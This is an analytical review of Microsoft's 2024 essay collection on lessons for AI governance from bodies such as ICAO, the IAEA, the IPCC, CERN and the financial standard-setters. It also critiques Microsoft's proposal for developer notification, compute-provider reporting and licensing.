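# Microsoft's "Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI" (2024)

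## What is the volume, who wrote it, and how does it compare institutions?

Microsoft's *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* (2024) is a 98-page collection of essays on how states cooperate and what their experience might teach anyone trying to govern artificial intelligence. Eight outside experts wrote a little over half of it. They cover civil aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and finance, where governments have worked together for decades. Microsoft, which sells AI products and the cloud computing they run on, wrote the rest, including its own policy conclusions.

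The volume grew out of a debate in 2023, when people proposed governing AI through international bodies modeled on existing ones. Hendrix (2023), in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that comparisons with nuclear proliferation were common. Some people wanted a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Others wanted a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. In their chapter of the Microsoft volume, Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona note that people who call for an IPCC for AI sometimes idealize or misunderstand the IPCC.

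The choice of analogy matters because each institution suits a different problem. IAEA-style inspection makes sense if there is something dangerous that inspectors can find and count, while an IPCC-style panel makes sense if governments know too little about the danger or disagree about it.

According to the foreword, the sudden appearance of these acronyms in conversations about AI made Microsoft curious. The company looked for people who had studied the bodies or taken part in them, brought the group to its campus in Redmond, Washington, for a one-day workshop in October 2023, and afterwards asked the experts for chapters. The public debate had therefore largely picked the cases already. Besides the IAEA and the IPCC, they are:

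- the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets safety standards for civil aviation;
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund and govern;
- the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees minimum standards for banks;
- the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for risks to the world financial system on behalf of the G20 group of large economies;
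- the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and publicly lists countries that fall short.

The finance chapter also describes the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and which hosts the Basel Committee and the FSB.

### The contributors and Microsoft's own chapters

| Chapter | Contributors and their posts in 2024 | Relation to the body |
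|---|---|---|
| Theory | Julia C. Morse, assistant professor of political science, University of California, Santa Barbara | Studies international organizations; wrote a book on the FATF |
| ICAO | David Heffernan, chair of the transportation and trade practice, and Rachel Schwartz, associate, both at the law firm Cozen O'Connor | Aviation lawyers |
| CERN | Sir Christopher Llewellyn Smith, emeritus professor of theoretical physics, University of Oxford | Director General of CERN, 1994–1998 |
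| IAEA | Trevor Findlay, principal fellow, University of Melbourne | Outside scholar; once sat on a UN advisory board on disarmament |
| IPCC | Diana Liverman, Regents Professor of geography, University of Arizona; Youba Sokona, vice chair of the IPCC | Both lead authors of IPCC reports |
| Finance | Christina Parajon Skinner, assistant professor, the Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania | Outside scholar |

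Three of the eight contributors wrote about an organization they had helped to run or had worked for unpaid. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a stake in the verdict. Llewellyn Smith calls CERN a success. Liverman and Sokona are much more critical of the IPCC, and end by regretting how little governments have done in response to its warnings. None of the posts in the table is in AI research, and this shows in what the chapters cover in detail; the aviation chapter, for example, doesn't mention AI.

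Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, signed the foreword. Chapter 1, which sets out Microsoft's framework and proposals, has no named individual author, and neither do the short closing chapter and the survey of the previous twelve months of AI diplomacy that follows it. Chapter 1 comes before the experts' chapters, so people who read the volume in order see Microsoft's interpretation of the cases before the cases themselves. The closing chapter also has a box of six "key lessons" from Microsoft, which are separate from the five that Morse draws in her chapter.

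Microsoft launched the volume with a blog post on 17 May 2024 and released an updated version on 23 September, which is why a copy of the post on the company's site carries a September date. In a note above that copy, Smith and Crampton (2024), in *Global governance*, wrote that Microsoft had hosted or joined more than a dozen conversations about the book since May. Participants had urged a more explicit focus on grounding policy in strong science and on closing the gaps where policymaking had moved ahead of the science. Several suggested pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity as further domains to learn from. The suggestion of further domains is fair, because the original selection followed the acronyms then in circulation and so left out the licensing of medicines, an obvious example of testing a product before its sale.

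### From treaties to informal bodies

Morse's chapter provides a common vocabulary for comparing institutions as different as a physics laboratory and a committee of central bankers. She begins with history because she sees each institution as the product of a moment when states' interests happened to align.

Morse traces modern global governance to the Second World War. In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed on principles such as respect for sovereignty and open trade, and five months later twenty-six countries at war with the Axis powers endorsed them. Roosevelt had concluded from the League of Nations' failure to prevent the war that its successor would need the power to enforce decisions and the United States as a member. The United Nations is a compromise in which a Security Council of fifteen states is responsible for enforcement and the General Assembly, where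 every member has a seat, controls the budget. States continued to found organizations by treaty. Morse counts 66 of them in 1945 and 313 at the end of the Cold War. The treaties behind ICAO, CERN and the IAEA date from early in this growth, between 1944 and 1957.

After the Cold War, growth shifted from treaty bodies to informal organizations. Treaties take years to negotiate and were poorly suited to newer, more specialized problems. Morse's examples include money laundering and sharing intelligence after terrorist attacks. States turned instead to task forces, clubs and networks of officials, which have no legal status, often little or no permanent staff, and fewer members than treaty bodies. They work through soft law, meaning standards that states or regulators agree to follow without a binding treaty. Nearly 150 of these organizations now exist, more than double the number at the end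 of the Cold War. Morse's model case is the FATF, which the G7, a group of rich democracies, started in 1989 to coordinate policy on money laundering. It has since grown to 39 members and taken on the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation.

Morse argues that a body can get more out of its members when its standards are not legally binding, because states are then more willing to revise the standards and to let other states examine their compliance closely. The Basel Committee, for example, could rewrite its rules within about three years of the 2008 financial crisis because it had no treaty to amend.

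The older bodies remained, creating what political scientists call a regime complex, in which several organizations work on the same issue, sometimes supporting each other and sometimes competing. For instance, states have given FATF recommendations, which are soft law, legal weight by writing them into Security Council resolutions. Morse concedes that having so many organizations involved makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. This difficulty also applies to her own comparison, much of which credits results to particular bodies.

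### Keohane's three purposes

Morse's comparison borrows from Robert Keohane, a political scientist with whom she has published. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states set up international institutions to reduce information asymmetries, establish legal liability and reduce transaction costs. Morse rewords these reasons for general readers, writing that international organizations facilitate the flow of information, intensify the consequences of rule breaking, and lower the costs of cooperation.

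Information comes first because states that understand a problem differently will struggle to solve it together. When scientists and policymakers called for a climate panel in 1988, much was still uncertain about global warming, including how far human activity caused it. Each IPCC report narrowed the disagreement among governments and, because the reports were public, among citizens and companies as well. Providing information can also mean agreeing on what good conduct looks like or checking whether states live up to it. Morse notes that when institutions try to build a broad consensus, wide participation makes the findings more legitimate but slows the process and lets reluctant governments say they are waiting for the final consensus.

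No world police force punishes states that break their commitments, so the second purpose usually depends on reputation and other people's self-interest. Since 2010 the FATF has published "black" and "grey" lists of countries that fail to meet its standards. The lists impose no penalty, but banks elsewhere respond by charging clients from a listed country more and delaying their transactions, which hurts that country's own banks. Morse calls this kind of enforcement extremely effective, citing her own book. Skinner is less positive in the finance chapter, noting that the FATF has had more difficulty than the Basel Committee in securing widespread compliance. Both can be right, because a listing may well sway a government that worries about its banks, while many of the countries the FATF deals with lack the capacity or the will to enforce its standards.

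Morse also says when each kind of pressure is likely to fail. Reputational pressure works among states with similar priorities but falls short where their interests diverge. Leaving punishment to markets or powerful states depends on their having a reason to punish. The IAEA can seek formal legal enforcement by reporting a state to the Security Council, but such enforcement is unlikely to override a government's core security concerns.

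The third purpose she identifies is to reduce the time and effort that cooperation takes. A standing organization does this by bringing the same delegates together every year or by keeping experts on staff. CERN does it by giving physicists from all over the world a shared facility where they work on a narrow set of topics. These arrangements also have drawbacks. Permanent staffs tend to expand their authority in ways that states did not foresee, scientific findings don't oblige governments to act, and networks of officials can come to exclude developing countries.

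The three purposes categorize the jobs that international bodies do, not the bodies themselves, so one body can serve several purposes. The IAEA appears under all three in Morse's chapter because it monitors nuclear material, reports violators and helps poorer countries use the technology. Microsoft takes up this idea when it argues for thinking about these jobs, or governance functions, before asking which body to copy.

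### Morse's five lessons for AI

Morse's first lesson, and in her words the most essential, is that states must settle what they want a new organization to do before they design it. She would have governments ask which cooperation problem is the most urgent, and she matches a model to each answer:

- If states do not agree that AI poses significant risks and first need to build up basic knowledge, the IPCC may be the best model.
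- If the risks are clear and agreed best practice would be enough to avoid them, a standard-setter like the Basel Committee might work.
- If some risks are clear but states expect that some parties will not follow the standards, the better model may be the FATF or ICAO, which set standards and leave enforcement to markets or to individual governments.

The IAEA is missing from this list, although Hendrix found people calling for an AI version of it in June 2023. Morse does not rule out that model, but her explanation of why states accept IAEA inspectors gives some reason for doubt. American and Soviet interests coincided on this issue, which was rare, and states without nuclear weapons accepted intrusive checks in exchange for access to technology they could not otherwise get. Anyone proposing an IAEA for AI would have to say what the equivalent bargain is. The rule itself can also be difficult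 to apply, because governments may disagree about which of the three situations they are in. It is easier to apply to one risk at a time than to AI as a whole.

The second lesson concerns political leadership. Morse links the success of the IAEA, ICAO and the FATF directly to the support of powerful countries, above all the United States. She also appeals to self-interest, arguing that whoever moves first has more influence because shaping new norms is easier than disrupting established ones.

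Third, early agreements set the tone for later ones but need not be complete. Most organizations widen their mandates over time, so Morse recommends starting where the major powers already agree, for example on preventing the use of AI to create biological weapons, and perhaps leaving military AI until later. She cites terrorism, where countries have negotiated thirteen international conventions and protocols against specific kinds of terrorism without agreeing on what the word means. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required every state to legislate against terrorism without defining it, whereas the General Assembly has spent more than twenty years on a comprehensive convention and still has none. This is consistent with the first lesson because states can act without a shared definition as long as they agree on what they are trying to stop.

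The fourth lesson is that an institution's practical effect does not always match its legal authority. The Security Council can authorize war but rarely does, even after serious violations. The FATF's recommendations have spread across 200 economies even though it has no legal status.

A new AI body would join more than 400 existing formal and informal organizations, and AI touches the work of those concerned with security, development, climate and human rights. Morse expects some of them to demand a say or resist, but she thinks skillful governments could use the UN Security Council and General Assembly to endorse new standards. She is also open to having separate bodies assess risks, set standards and promote the transfer of technology. She advises starting with like-minded partners and adding others later, which is faster but, she acknowledges, makes global legitimacy harder to win.

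## What do the five case studies show?

The five case studies explain how each body does its job, and most discuss its failings frankly. Three chapters end with advice on AI, while those on aviation and finance leave the implications to the reader.

### ICAO: standards that other states enforce

ICAO's 193 member states share one rulebook for civil aviation. By ICAO's own count it holds more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters that range from flight recorders to the transport of lithium batteries. States are expected to conform to a standard but only to try to follow a recommended practice. In Microsoft's volume, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz trace how a standard comes into being:

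1. The Council, made up of 36 states that the full membership elects for three years, refers a safety issue to the Air Navigation Commission. The Council appoints the commission's 19 members from people whom states nominate.
2. One of the commission's 17 technical panels researches the issue and may draft a standard. The experts on a panel do not represent the states that recommended them.
3. The commission finalizes the draft and sends it to the Council, where two-thirds of the members must approve it.
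4. Member states then have three months to object. Unless a majority does, the standard takes effect four months after the Council adopted it.

The process usually takes about two years. Because silence counts as consent at the last step, a few reluctant governments cannot block a standard. A state can announce that it will deviate from a standard, but other states may then refuse to approve its airlines.

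ICAO audits governments and publishes the results, but it can't punish them. States with large aviation markets do that instead. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its aviation authority did not meet ICAO's minimum standards. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after its specialists had made several visits to help fix the problems, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The FAA judges other countries by ICAO's standards instead of its own regulations, which makes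 a downgrade harder to dismiss as American protectionism.

This arrangement works best for safety, where every member wants roughly the same thing. Heffernan and Schwartz concede that politics and bureaucracy slow ICAO down in emergencies, which is why individual states had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. The European Union lost patience over aircraft emissions and devised its own scheme. ICAO's compromise remains controversial, and China and Russia declined to join its voluntary first phase. Since the September 11 attacks, states have also increasingly set their own security rules.

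An AI version would depend on governments' ability to keep noncompliant products out of their markets. They can do this with an airline, and perhaps with a company that sells AI services to large businesses, but hardly with a model that anyone can download. Two years is also a long time to wait for a standard when the technology changes every few months.

### IAEA: inspections in exchange for technology

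President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as a kind of bank that would collect nuclear material from advanced countries and distribute it for medicine, farming and power. The plan failed, partly because the United States and then the Soviet Union began supplying other countries directly. The agency became an inspectorate instead.

States without nuclear weapons declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. About 200 agency inspectors visit sites to check these declarations, and the agency also uses seals, laboratory samples, cameras and satellite images. If the agency's 35-member board finds a violation, it can report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the chapter, considers this the deepest intrusion on national sovereignty that states have yet devised. Like Morse, he says states accept it because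 they are offered nuclear technology, and he adds that they also benefit from an orderly system.

States have unequal duties to accept nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, makes inspections compulsory for states without nuclear weapons but not for the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the treaty, yet they can sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency and judge whether others have broken it. The most intrusive inspections, which the agency introduced after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, are voluntary. Iran, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are among the states that have not agreed to them.

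The North Korea case shows that enforcement can come years after detection. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), inspectors began work in 1992 and soon found signs of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused access to two suspect sites, and on 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after a nuclear test, as UN News reported in *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*. The volume wrongly dates both these sanctions and the Chernobyl reactor accident to 1996. The accident happened on 26 April 1986, as the IAEA's *The 1986 Chornobyl nuclear power plant accident* confirms. The error about the sanctions is more serious because it makes a thirteen-year delay look like three years.

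Inspectors also still need the consent of the state they are inspecting, even though the IAEA has the legal power to inspect that people usually admire. Murphy (2026) reported in November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that Iran had not let the agency into the facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

Findlay has three main pieces of advice for an AI regime, and the first is to involve industry from the beginning. The IAEA kept nuclear companies at arm's length, which was understandable in the 1950s, when governments ran almost the whole industry. In AI, a few corporations have much of the expertise. He suggests looking at the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments.

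He would also give no single state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until every state on a list has joined, including India, Pakistan and North Korea. It is still not in force, so its organization operates provisionally and cannot inspect the site of a suspected test.

Finally, Findlay wants an AI regime to avoid a permanent division into haves and have-nots. This is hard to reconcile with the bargain he praises, since states accept inspections in exchange for technology only if they can't easily get that technology elsewhere.

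He expects AI to be harder to govern than nuclear technology. A bomb requires material that someone has to mine, process and enrich, whereas any citizen of any country might misuse AI. The contrast is strongest for finished models, which people can copy easily. Training the largest models still takes many specialized chips, which inspectors could in principle count.

### Finance: rules without legal force

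Financial regulators cooperate because risky business moves wherever the rules are weakest. Christina Parajon Skinner explains how the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF try to prevent this without the power to make law. Officials from member countries agree on common standards, and each government then writes them into its own rules. Under the Basel Committee's charter, the standards have no legal force, but members commit to implementing them in full for their internationally active banks.

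This second stage can be slow. The Basel Committee adopted its third set of bank standards in 2010, and the United States had still not finished implementing them when Skinner wrote. US regulators have to adapt such standards to the American system and invite public comment before they become binding. Morse is right that informal bodies can revise their standards quickly, but the revisions may not affect banks for more than a decade.

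Members put pressure on each other through peer review. FATF evaluators, for example, examine a country's laws and then visit to see evidence that the laws work. The FATF publishes every report, and its black and grey lists add pressure from the markets. The Basel Committee publishes graded assessments of its members' rules.

It is less clear how much harm these standards have prevented. Skinner cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of the world's economic output each year, and the Basel Committee was more than thirty years old when the 2008 financial crisis began. These facts suggest that the wide adoption of a standard is weak evidence of its effect. They don't prove that the system failed, because nobody knows how much worse things would have been without the standards.

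Skinner's main worry is accountability. The officials who write the standards are unelected, and no national legislature authorized the bodies where they meet, yet their standards often become national law and cost banks a great deal. Outsiders struggle to learn who sits on the working groups, let alone what interests they have. She warns that this opacity makes it easy for special interests to capture the process. She also expects stricter standards to raise more questions about legitimacy, and she doubts that the system can last without broad political support at home.

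Her warning complicates Findlay's advice to bring in industry early. AI companies have knowledge that regulators need, but they would also be helping to write their own rules. The labor organization that Findlay mentions at least gives industry a formal and visible role, which is easier to police than influence over an anonymous working group.

### IPCC: agreement on the science, and what it leaves undone

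Governments and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership nominate the people who write its reports, most of whom work unpaid in their spare time. Each chapter has two or three coordinating authors and between ten and twenty lead authors. Outside experts comment on a first draft and governments on a second. At a final meeting, government delegates go through the Summary for Policy Makers, the part of a report that journalists and politicians read, sentence by sentence until they agree on it.

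The latest report on the impacts of climate change cites 34,000 articles, and its writing team answered 62,000 review comments. A major assessment takes up to four years, and the full set of reports has grown from about 1,000 pages to more than 10,000.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for governments to disown the findings later, but it also lets them weaken the findings. Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona write that some delegations clearly try to limit the conclusions, and that scientists sometimes tone down their own text. The panel avoids naming particular countries or companies as responsible for emissions, although negotiators need to know who should cut emissions and who should pay.

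The IPCC has still had real influence. Its 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C led companies and governments to make new pledges and gave climate protesters a target to cite. But over the panel's lifetime, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from about 350 parts per million in 1988 to 420 in 2023, and annual greenhouse gas emissions grew from about 38 to almost 55 gigatons. Liverman and Sokona attribute the weak response to causes such as fossil fuel subsidies, obstruction by oil, gas and coal companies, and the voluntary nature of the Paris climate agreement, none of which an expert panel can remove. Their main lesson for AI is that a new body must speed up solutions as well as deepen knowledge, and must not distract from action.

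They also ask whether the most important knowledge about AI is in open, peer-reviewed literature. If it isn't, someone has to find a way to use what companies and defense agencies know without creating conflicts of interest or security risks, and the authors do not propose one. The question is fundamental to the IPCC model because a panel that relied on published papers would see only what AI developers had chosen to publish, often after they had moved on to newer models.

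Liverman and Sokona also stress that the IPCC matters largely because governments negotiating under the UN climate convention request its reports and use them. An AI panel without a comparable forum would have to find another way to turn its findings into decisions.

### CERN: a shared laboratory

Twelve European governments created CERN by treaty in the early 1950s to build machines that none of them could afford alone. CERN had 23 member states when the volume appeared, and more than 13,000 physicists from around the world used its facilities. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. The director general may not take instructions from any government.

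CERN's members pay in cash, in proportion to national income, and CERN buys equipment through open bidding. Sir Christopher Llewellyn Smith contrasts this with ITER, an international fusion reactor to which members mostly contribute components. Different countries have built parts of the same large ITER component, which has caused technical problems and raised costs.

CERN still has to manage the politics of a shared budget. If the lowest bidder comes from a country that already gets its fair share of contracts, CERN may let firms from countries that get less than their share match the price, as long as their original bids were within 20% of it. Financial recommendations also need the support of members that together pay 70% of the budget, which gives large contributors extra protection.

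Llewellyn Smith admits fewer weaknesses than the other authors. For instance, he counts the rule that every member must ratify a change to the treaty as a source of stability rather than a weakness. He does report that political divisions can override scientific openness. The member states decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when the existing agreements expired in 2024.

For an AI organization, Llewellyn Smith offers a list of choices that its founders would have to make:

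- how open its research should be, and how to keep it independent of governments and the military;
- whether to attach it to an existing institution, which would let it start quickly;
- how to involve private companies, perhaps as observers or associates;
- whether a neutral parent such as UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, should bring the members together, as it did for a Middle Eastern research center that includes Iran, Israel and Palestine;
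- whether members should contribute cash, which would mostly buy computing power, or equipment and services.

The list is practical and would suit a shared laboratory for AI safety research. It is less useful for regulation, because CERN is not a regulator. The rule on publication might also need changing, since the details of a dangerous AI capability could help people misuse it. Llewellyn Smith is more cautious about the role of companies than Findlay, whose labor model gives industry representation alongside governments.

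### What the selection can show

All five chapters are about institutions that survived. Heffernan and Schwartz suggest that ICAO's endurance is in some respects its greatest success. Studying survivors is a good way to learn how a lasting institution works, but it can't establish which features made it last, because failed institutions may have had the same ones. The League of Nations, for example, which Morse mentions only as background, also had a treaty and a permanent staff. Survival also doesn't prove that an institution solved its problem, as the climate figures show.

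The case studies mention failures only in passing, but some of the most useful advice comes from those failures. Findlay bases his warning about vetoes on the test ban treaty, not on the IAEA. Llewellyn Smith credits part of CERN's success to members' trust in its managers, who have faced only one major external review. He notes that historians partly blame near-constant government reviews for the demise of the Superconducting Super Collider, an American rival. A chapter on that project could have tested his explanation, because the two laboratories pursued similar physics under very different oversight.

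## What does Microsoft propose, and does it follow from the cases?

Microsoft's main conclusion is that people should focus less on which institution to copy and more on which governance functions AI needs. ICAO sets global standards, the IPCC builds scientific consensus and the FSB monitors new threats to financial stability. AI needs all three functions, so there is no need to choose just one of the bodies proposed as models in 2023.

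The functions are part of a three-layer system. Industry writes standards based on practical experience, with help from academics and civil society. Domestic regulation builds on those standards, either for one sector, such as health, or for AI in general. International governance addresses problems that no country can manage alone, such as when a criminal in one country uses a system built by a company in another to attack a third.

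At the international layer, Microsoft wants three outcomes. Governments should manage globally significant risks, for example that AI speeds up the development of biological weapons. They should achieve regulatory interoperability, which means national rules consistent enough for a company to meet them without duplicated or conflicting work. And progress should be inclusive, with wide access to AI and its benefits. Four functions serve these outcomes:

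| Function | Bodies that perform it | Outcomes it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and managing risks | IAEA, FSB | Risk governance |
| Setting standards | ICAO, IAEA, Basel Committee, FSB, FATF | All three |
| Building scientific consensus | IPCC | All three |
| Widening access to resources | CERN, IAEA | Inclusive progress, interoperability |

This approach predates the May 2024 volume. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted possible AI bodies by function. Two months before the volume appeared, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several overlapping institutions instead of a single one. Later scholarship has mostly taken a similar view. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found several proposals that combine features of the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and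 ICAO, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that every analogy with an existing inspection regime has significant limits.

Separating functions from institutions has a drawback, however. As Microsoft notes, states accept IAEA inspections in exchange for technical help. If separate AI bodies handled safety and access, a state could accept the help and refuse the oversight. The legal setting matters too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty backs the IAEA, while no comparable regime backs ICAO or the FATF. An AI body that copied the IAEA's monitoring without such a treaty would have much less power than the IAEA.

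But a function can gain new support when it moves to another institution, as FATF recommendations did when the Security Council included them in resolutions. Microsoft's own risk proposal also contains the beginnings of a bargain, because developers would eventually have to meet safety standards to rent large amounts of computing power.

### Notification, matching and licensing

The risk proposal is the most detailed part of Microsoft's chapter. It would work as follows:

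1. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, agrees on the most serious risks, on ways to measure them and on adequate safeguards. Outside experts contribute, as they do on ICAO's technical panels.
2. Before training a highly capable model, a developer notifies its home government and describes its risk assessment and safeguards.
3. Compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, apply know-your-customer rules like those that banks use to track large transactions. They ask the developer for proof of notification and tell their own government when they grant access to a very large amount of computing power.
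4. Governments share this information and match each developer's notification with the compute provider's report.
5. Once the standards are ready, a highly capable model needs safety approval from the developer's home government or from an assessor that the network has accredited. Other participating countries recognize the approval.
6. Compute providers need a license from their home government. To get one, they must secure their infrastructure and apply the customer rules, which by now include checking that developers have safety approval.

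In this design, each company answers only to its home government. Foreign inspectors have no role because Microsoft expects many governments to worry that inspections would leak sensitive information.

Information exchange between governments has a precedent outside the volume's five cases. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the World Health Organization, whose International Health Regulations are legally binding and cover epidemic reporting. Disease surveillance resembles Microsoft's scheme in that one government's early warning is useful to all the others.

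The scope of Microsoft's proposals depends on which models count as highly capable. In 2024 regulators used the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough guide. The European Union set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the United States at 10²⁶. Microsoft accepted such thresholds for the time being but noted that they do not measure danger directly and need revision as algorithms become more efficient. It wanted to supplement or replace them with tests of what a model can do.

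A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations is five times the European threshold but only half the American one. Suppose each side applies its own threshold to both developers and compute providers. If an American developer rents the computing power from a European company, the company reports the run to its government, but the developer has no duty to notify anyone. Officials then can't tell from the missing notice whether the developer is hiding something or obeying American law. If a European developer rents from an American company, the developer gives notice but the company doesn't have to, so nobody confirms what the developer declared.

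Both companies would report the run under a common threshold of 10²⁵, but neither would under one of 10²⁶. Agreement on the threshold therefore has to come before the matching. Microsoft cited the gap between the two thresholds as a reason for the safety institutes to coordinate.

A common threshold would still leave a loophole. The developer could divide the same run equally among ten compute providers, each of which would see only 5 × 10²⁴ operations and have nothing to report. Splitting the run would slow training, because chips in different places exchange data more slowly than chips in one building. But it would appeal most to developers with something to hide, which are the ones the matching should catch.

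### Common rules and wider access

Microsoft's proposal for regulatory interoperability starts from a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 agreed on in October 2023. Because the code is fairly general, Microsoft wants technical standards and detailed guidance to accompany it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had begun to design a common framework for companies to report how they follow the code. Microsoft hoped regulators would draw on the same framework when writing their own requirements. Countries might eventually recognize each other's certificates, as the European Union already does with some partners for machinery, medical devices and marine equipment.

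The aviation case supports common rules mainly as a means to safety. Consistent rules can still be too weak, and a company that operates in many countries benefits from consistency even when they are. Microsoft argues that consistency and safety go together because companies could spend on safety what they now spend on redundant paperwork. This is plausible, but nothing in the proposal would make them do so.

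The program for inclusive progress covers access to computing power and models, training in AI skills, and "AI for good" (projects on problems such as disease and climate change). Microsoft names CERN and the IAEA as models for widening access, but most of its examples involve spending by individual governments and companies. One exception is a plan for a regional network of computing centers that would start in Chile and the Dominican Republic.

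Microsoft's proposal therefore bears only a slight resemblance to CERN, since it includes no common budget for AI. The company might reply that physicists need one enormous machine, while people who want to use AI need many different things, from internet connections to training courses. That is a good reason not to build one shared facility for all of them, but it doesn't rule out a shared laboratory for AI safety research.

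### What the plan borrows from aviation

Microsoft's risk proposal follows ICAO closely in several respects. In both, experts from many countries write the standards, national authorities apply them to their own companies, and other countries accept the results. As Heffernan and Schwartz explain in the aviation chapter, the United States and the European Union can already rely on each other's safety approvals, under an agreement which states that their systems are compatible enough to do so.

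In aviation and finance, though, outsiders also audit the national authorities. Microsoft describes these audits when it discusses the older institutions but leaves them out of its plan for AI. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could approve their models after a cursory test, and other countries would already have agreed to accept the approval. Accredited assessors would reduce this danger only where governments chose to use them. The simplest fix would be for the network of safety institutes to audit its members, which would fit the proposal's aims well.

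Microsoft's plan also lacks a penalty for staying outside the agreement. Mexico had a strong reason to fix its aviation authority because its airlines wanted to add flights to the United States. Under Microsoft's plan, developers in countries that haven't joined "could have the option" of notifying a participating government, but the chapter does not specify what happens if they decline.

The duties of compute providers come closest to an answer. A foreign developer that wanted to rent a large amount of computing power in a participating country would need proof of notification and, later, safety approval. The license would cover hosting as well as training, so the developer could not easily serve its customers from data centers in those countries either. This gives the agreement influence over companies that depend on rented computing power, but little over a developer with its own chips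 and a friendly government, which could train a model at home and offer it over the internet.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a harsher solution to the same problem. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell specialized chips to that country. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the report does not represent their employers' views.

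In the strictest version, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. International punishment usually fails because each government hopes another will take on the burden of imposing it. Under this version, punishment would follow automatically unless governments acted together to prevent it.

Microsoft's chapter cites this report only to support the claim that serious AI risks cross borders, and does not discuss the trade bans. The two designs otherwise have much in common, since both leave the supervision of companies to national regulators and put duties on data centers. Trager and colleagues go further by requiring data centers to account for every advanced chip they buy, which would help regulators find unreported computing power. Their suggested threshold is also lower, at 10²⁴ operations, so the run in the example above would be fifty times the threshold.

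Trade bans would be hard to apply. A carmaker might use an uncertified model to write a small part of its software, and a customs officer looking at the car could not tell. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also warn that the strict version could break down if a major market left.

They also identify a deeper difficulty with the aviation analogy. The five permanent members of the Security Council have similar interests in safe air travel and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge, and some might use a monitoring body to learn what rival companies can do. Oversight by home governments reduces this risk in both designs, but it cannot make rival states want the same rules.

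Governments could start Microsoft's milder plan sooner, which is a clear advantage. Shutting a country out because its models fail a safety test makes sense only after governments have agreed on the test, and Microsoft rightly described the science of AI evaluation in 2024 as unsettled. Morse also recommends beginning with like-minded countries and leaving the details for later. These are good reasons to introduce exclusion last, but they don't explain why the proposal doesn't cover countries that stay out, even though it anticipates safety approvals and licenses.

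### Can governments rely on the reports?

Matching two reports is a useful check only if they come from independent sources. When a developer trains a model in its own data center, the same company submits both the notification and the compute report. If the data center is secret, there is no report to match.

Later papers examine these problems in more detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals separately with locating computing hardware, checking that known hardware is not running a large training job, and confirming that safety evaluations are authentic. Microsoft's matching helps mainly with known hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, including some on the chips themselves and some that rely on people. Its methods include monitoring data-center networks, re-running part of a computation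 to check the result against what the company declared, and whistleblower programs.

Close allies may not need all this. Microsoft suggested building outward from the AI safety testing agreement that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024, and neither government has much reason to suspect the other of concealing a training run. An agreement that included rivals would be different. The nuclear case is itself an argument against relying on declarations, because Iraq ran a secret weapons program. Microsoft's chapter describes how the IAEA checks what states declare, but Microsoft's own design keeps only the declarations and adds a second company's report.

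### The warnings that Microsoft leaves out

Skinner's concerns about financial regulation apply with some force to a network of AI safety institutes, because unelected officials would write standards with advice from industry and governments would turn those standards into law. Microsoft would be both a regulated developer and a licensed compute provider under its own plan. It praises the FATF's peer reviews as nimble and effective, but its chapter does not discuss Skinner's warnings that special interests may capture such a process or that the public may not accept the results. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still lists capture by industry among the limitations that any institution governing AI would have to address.

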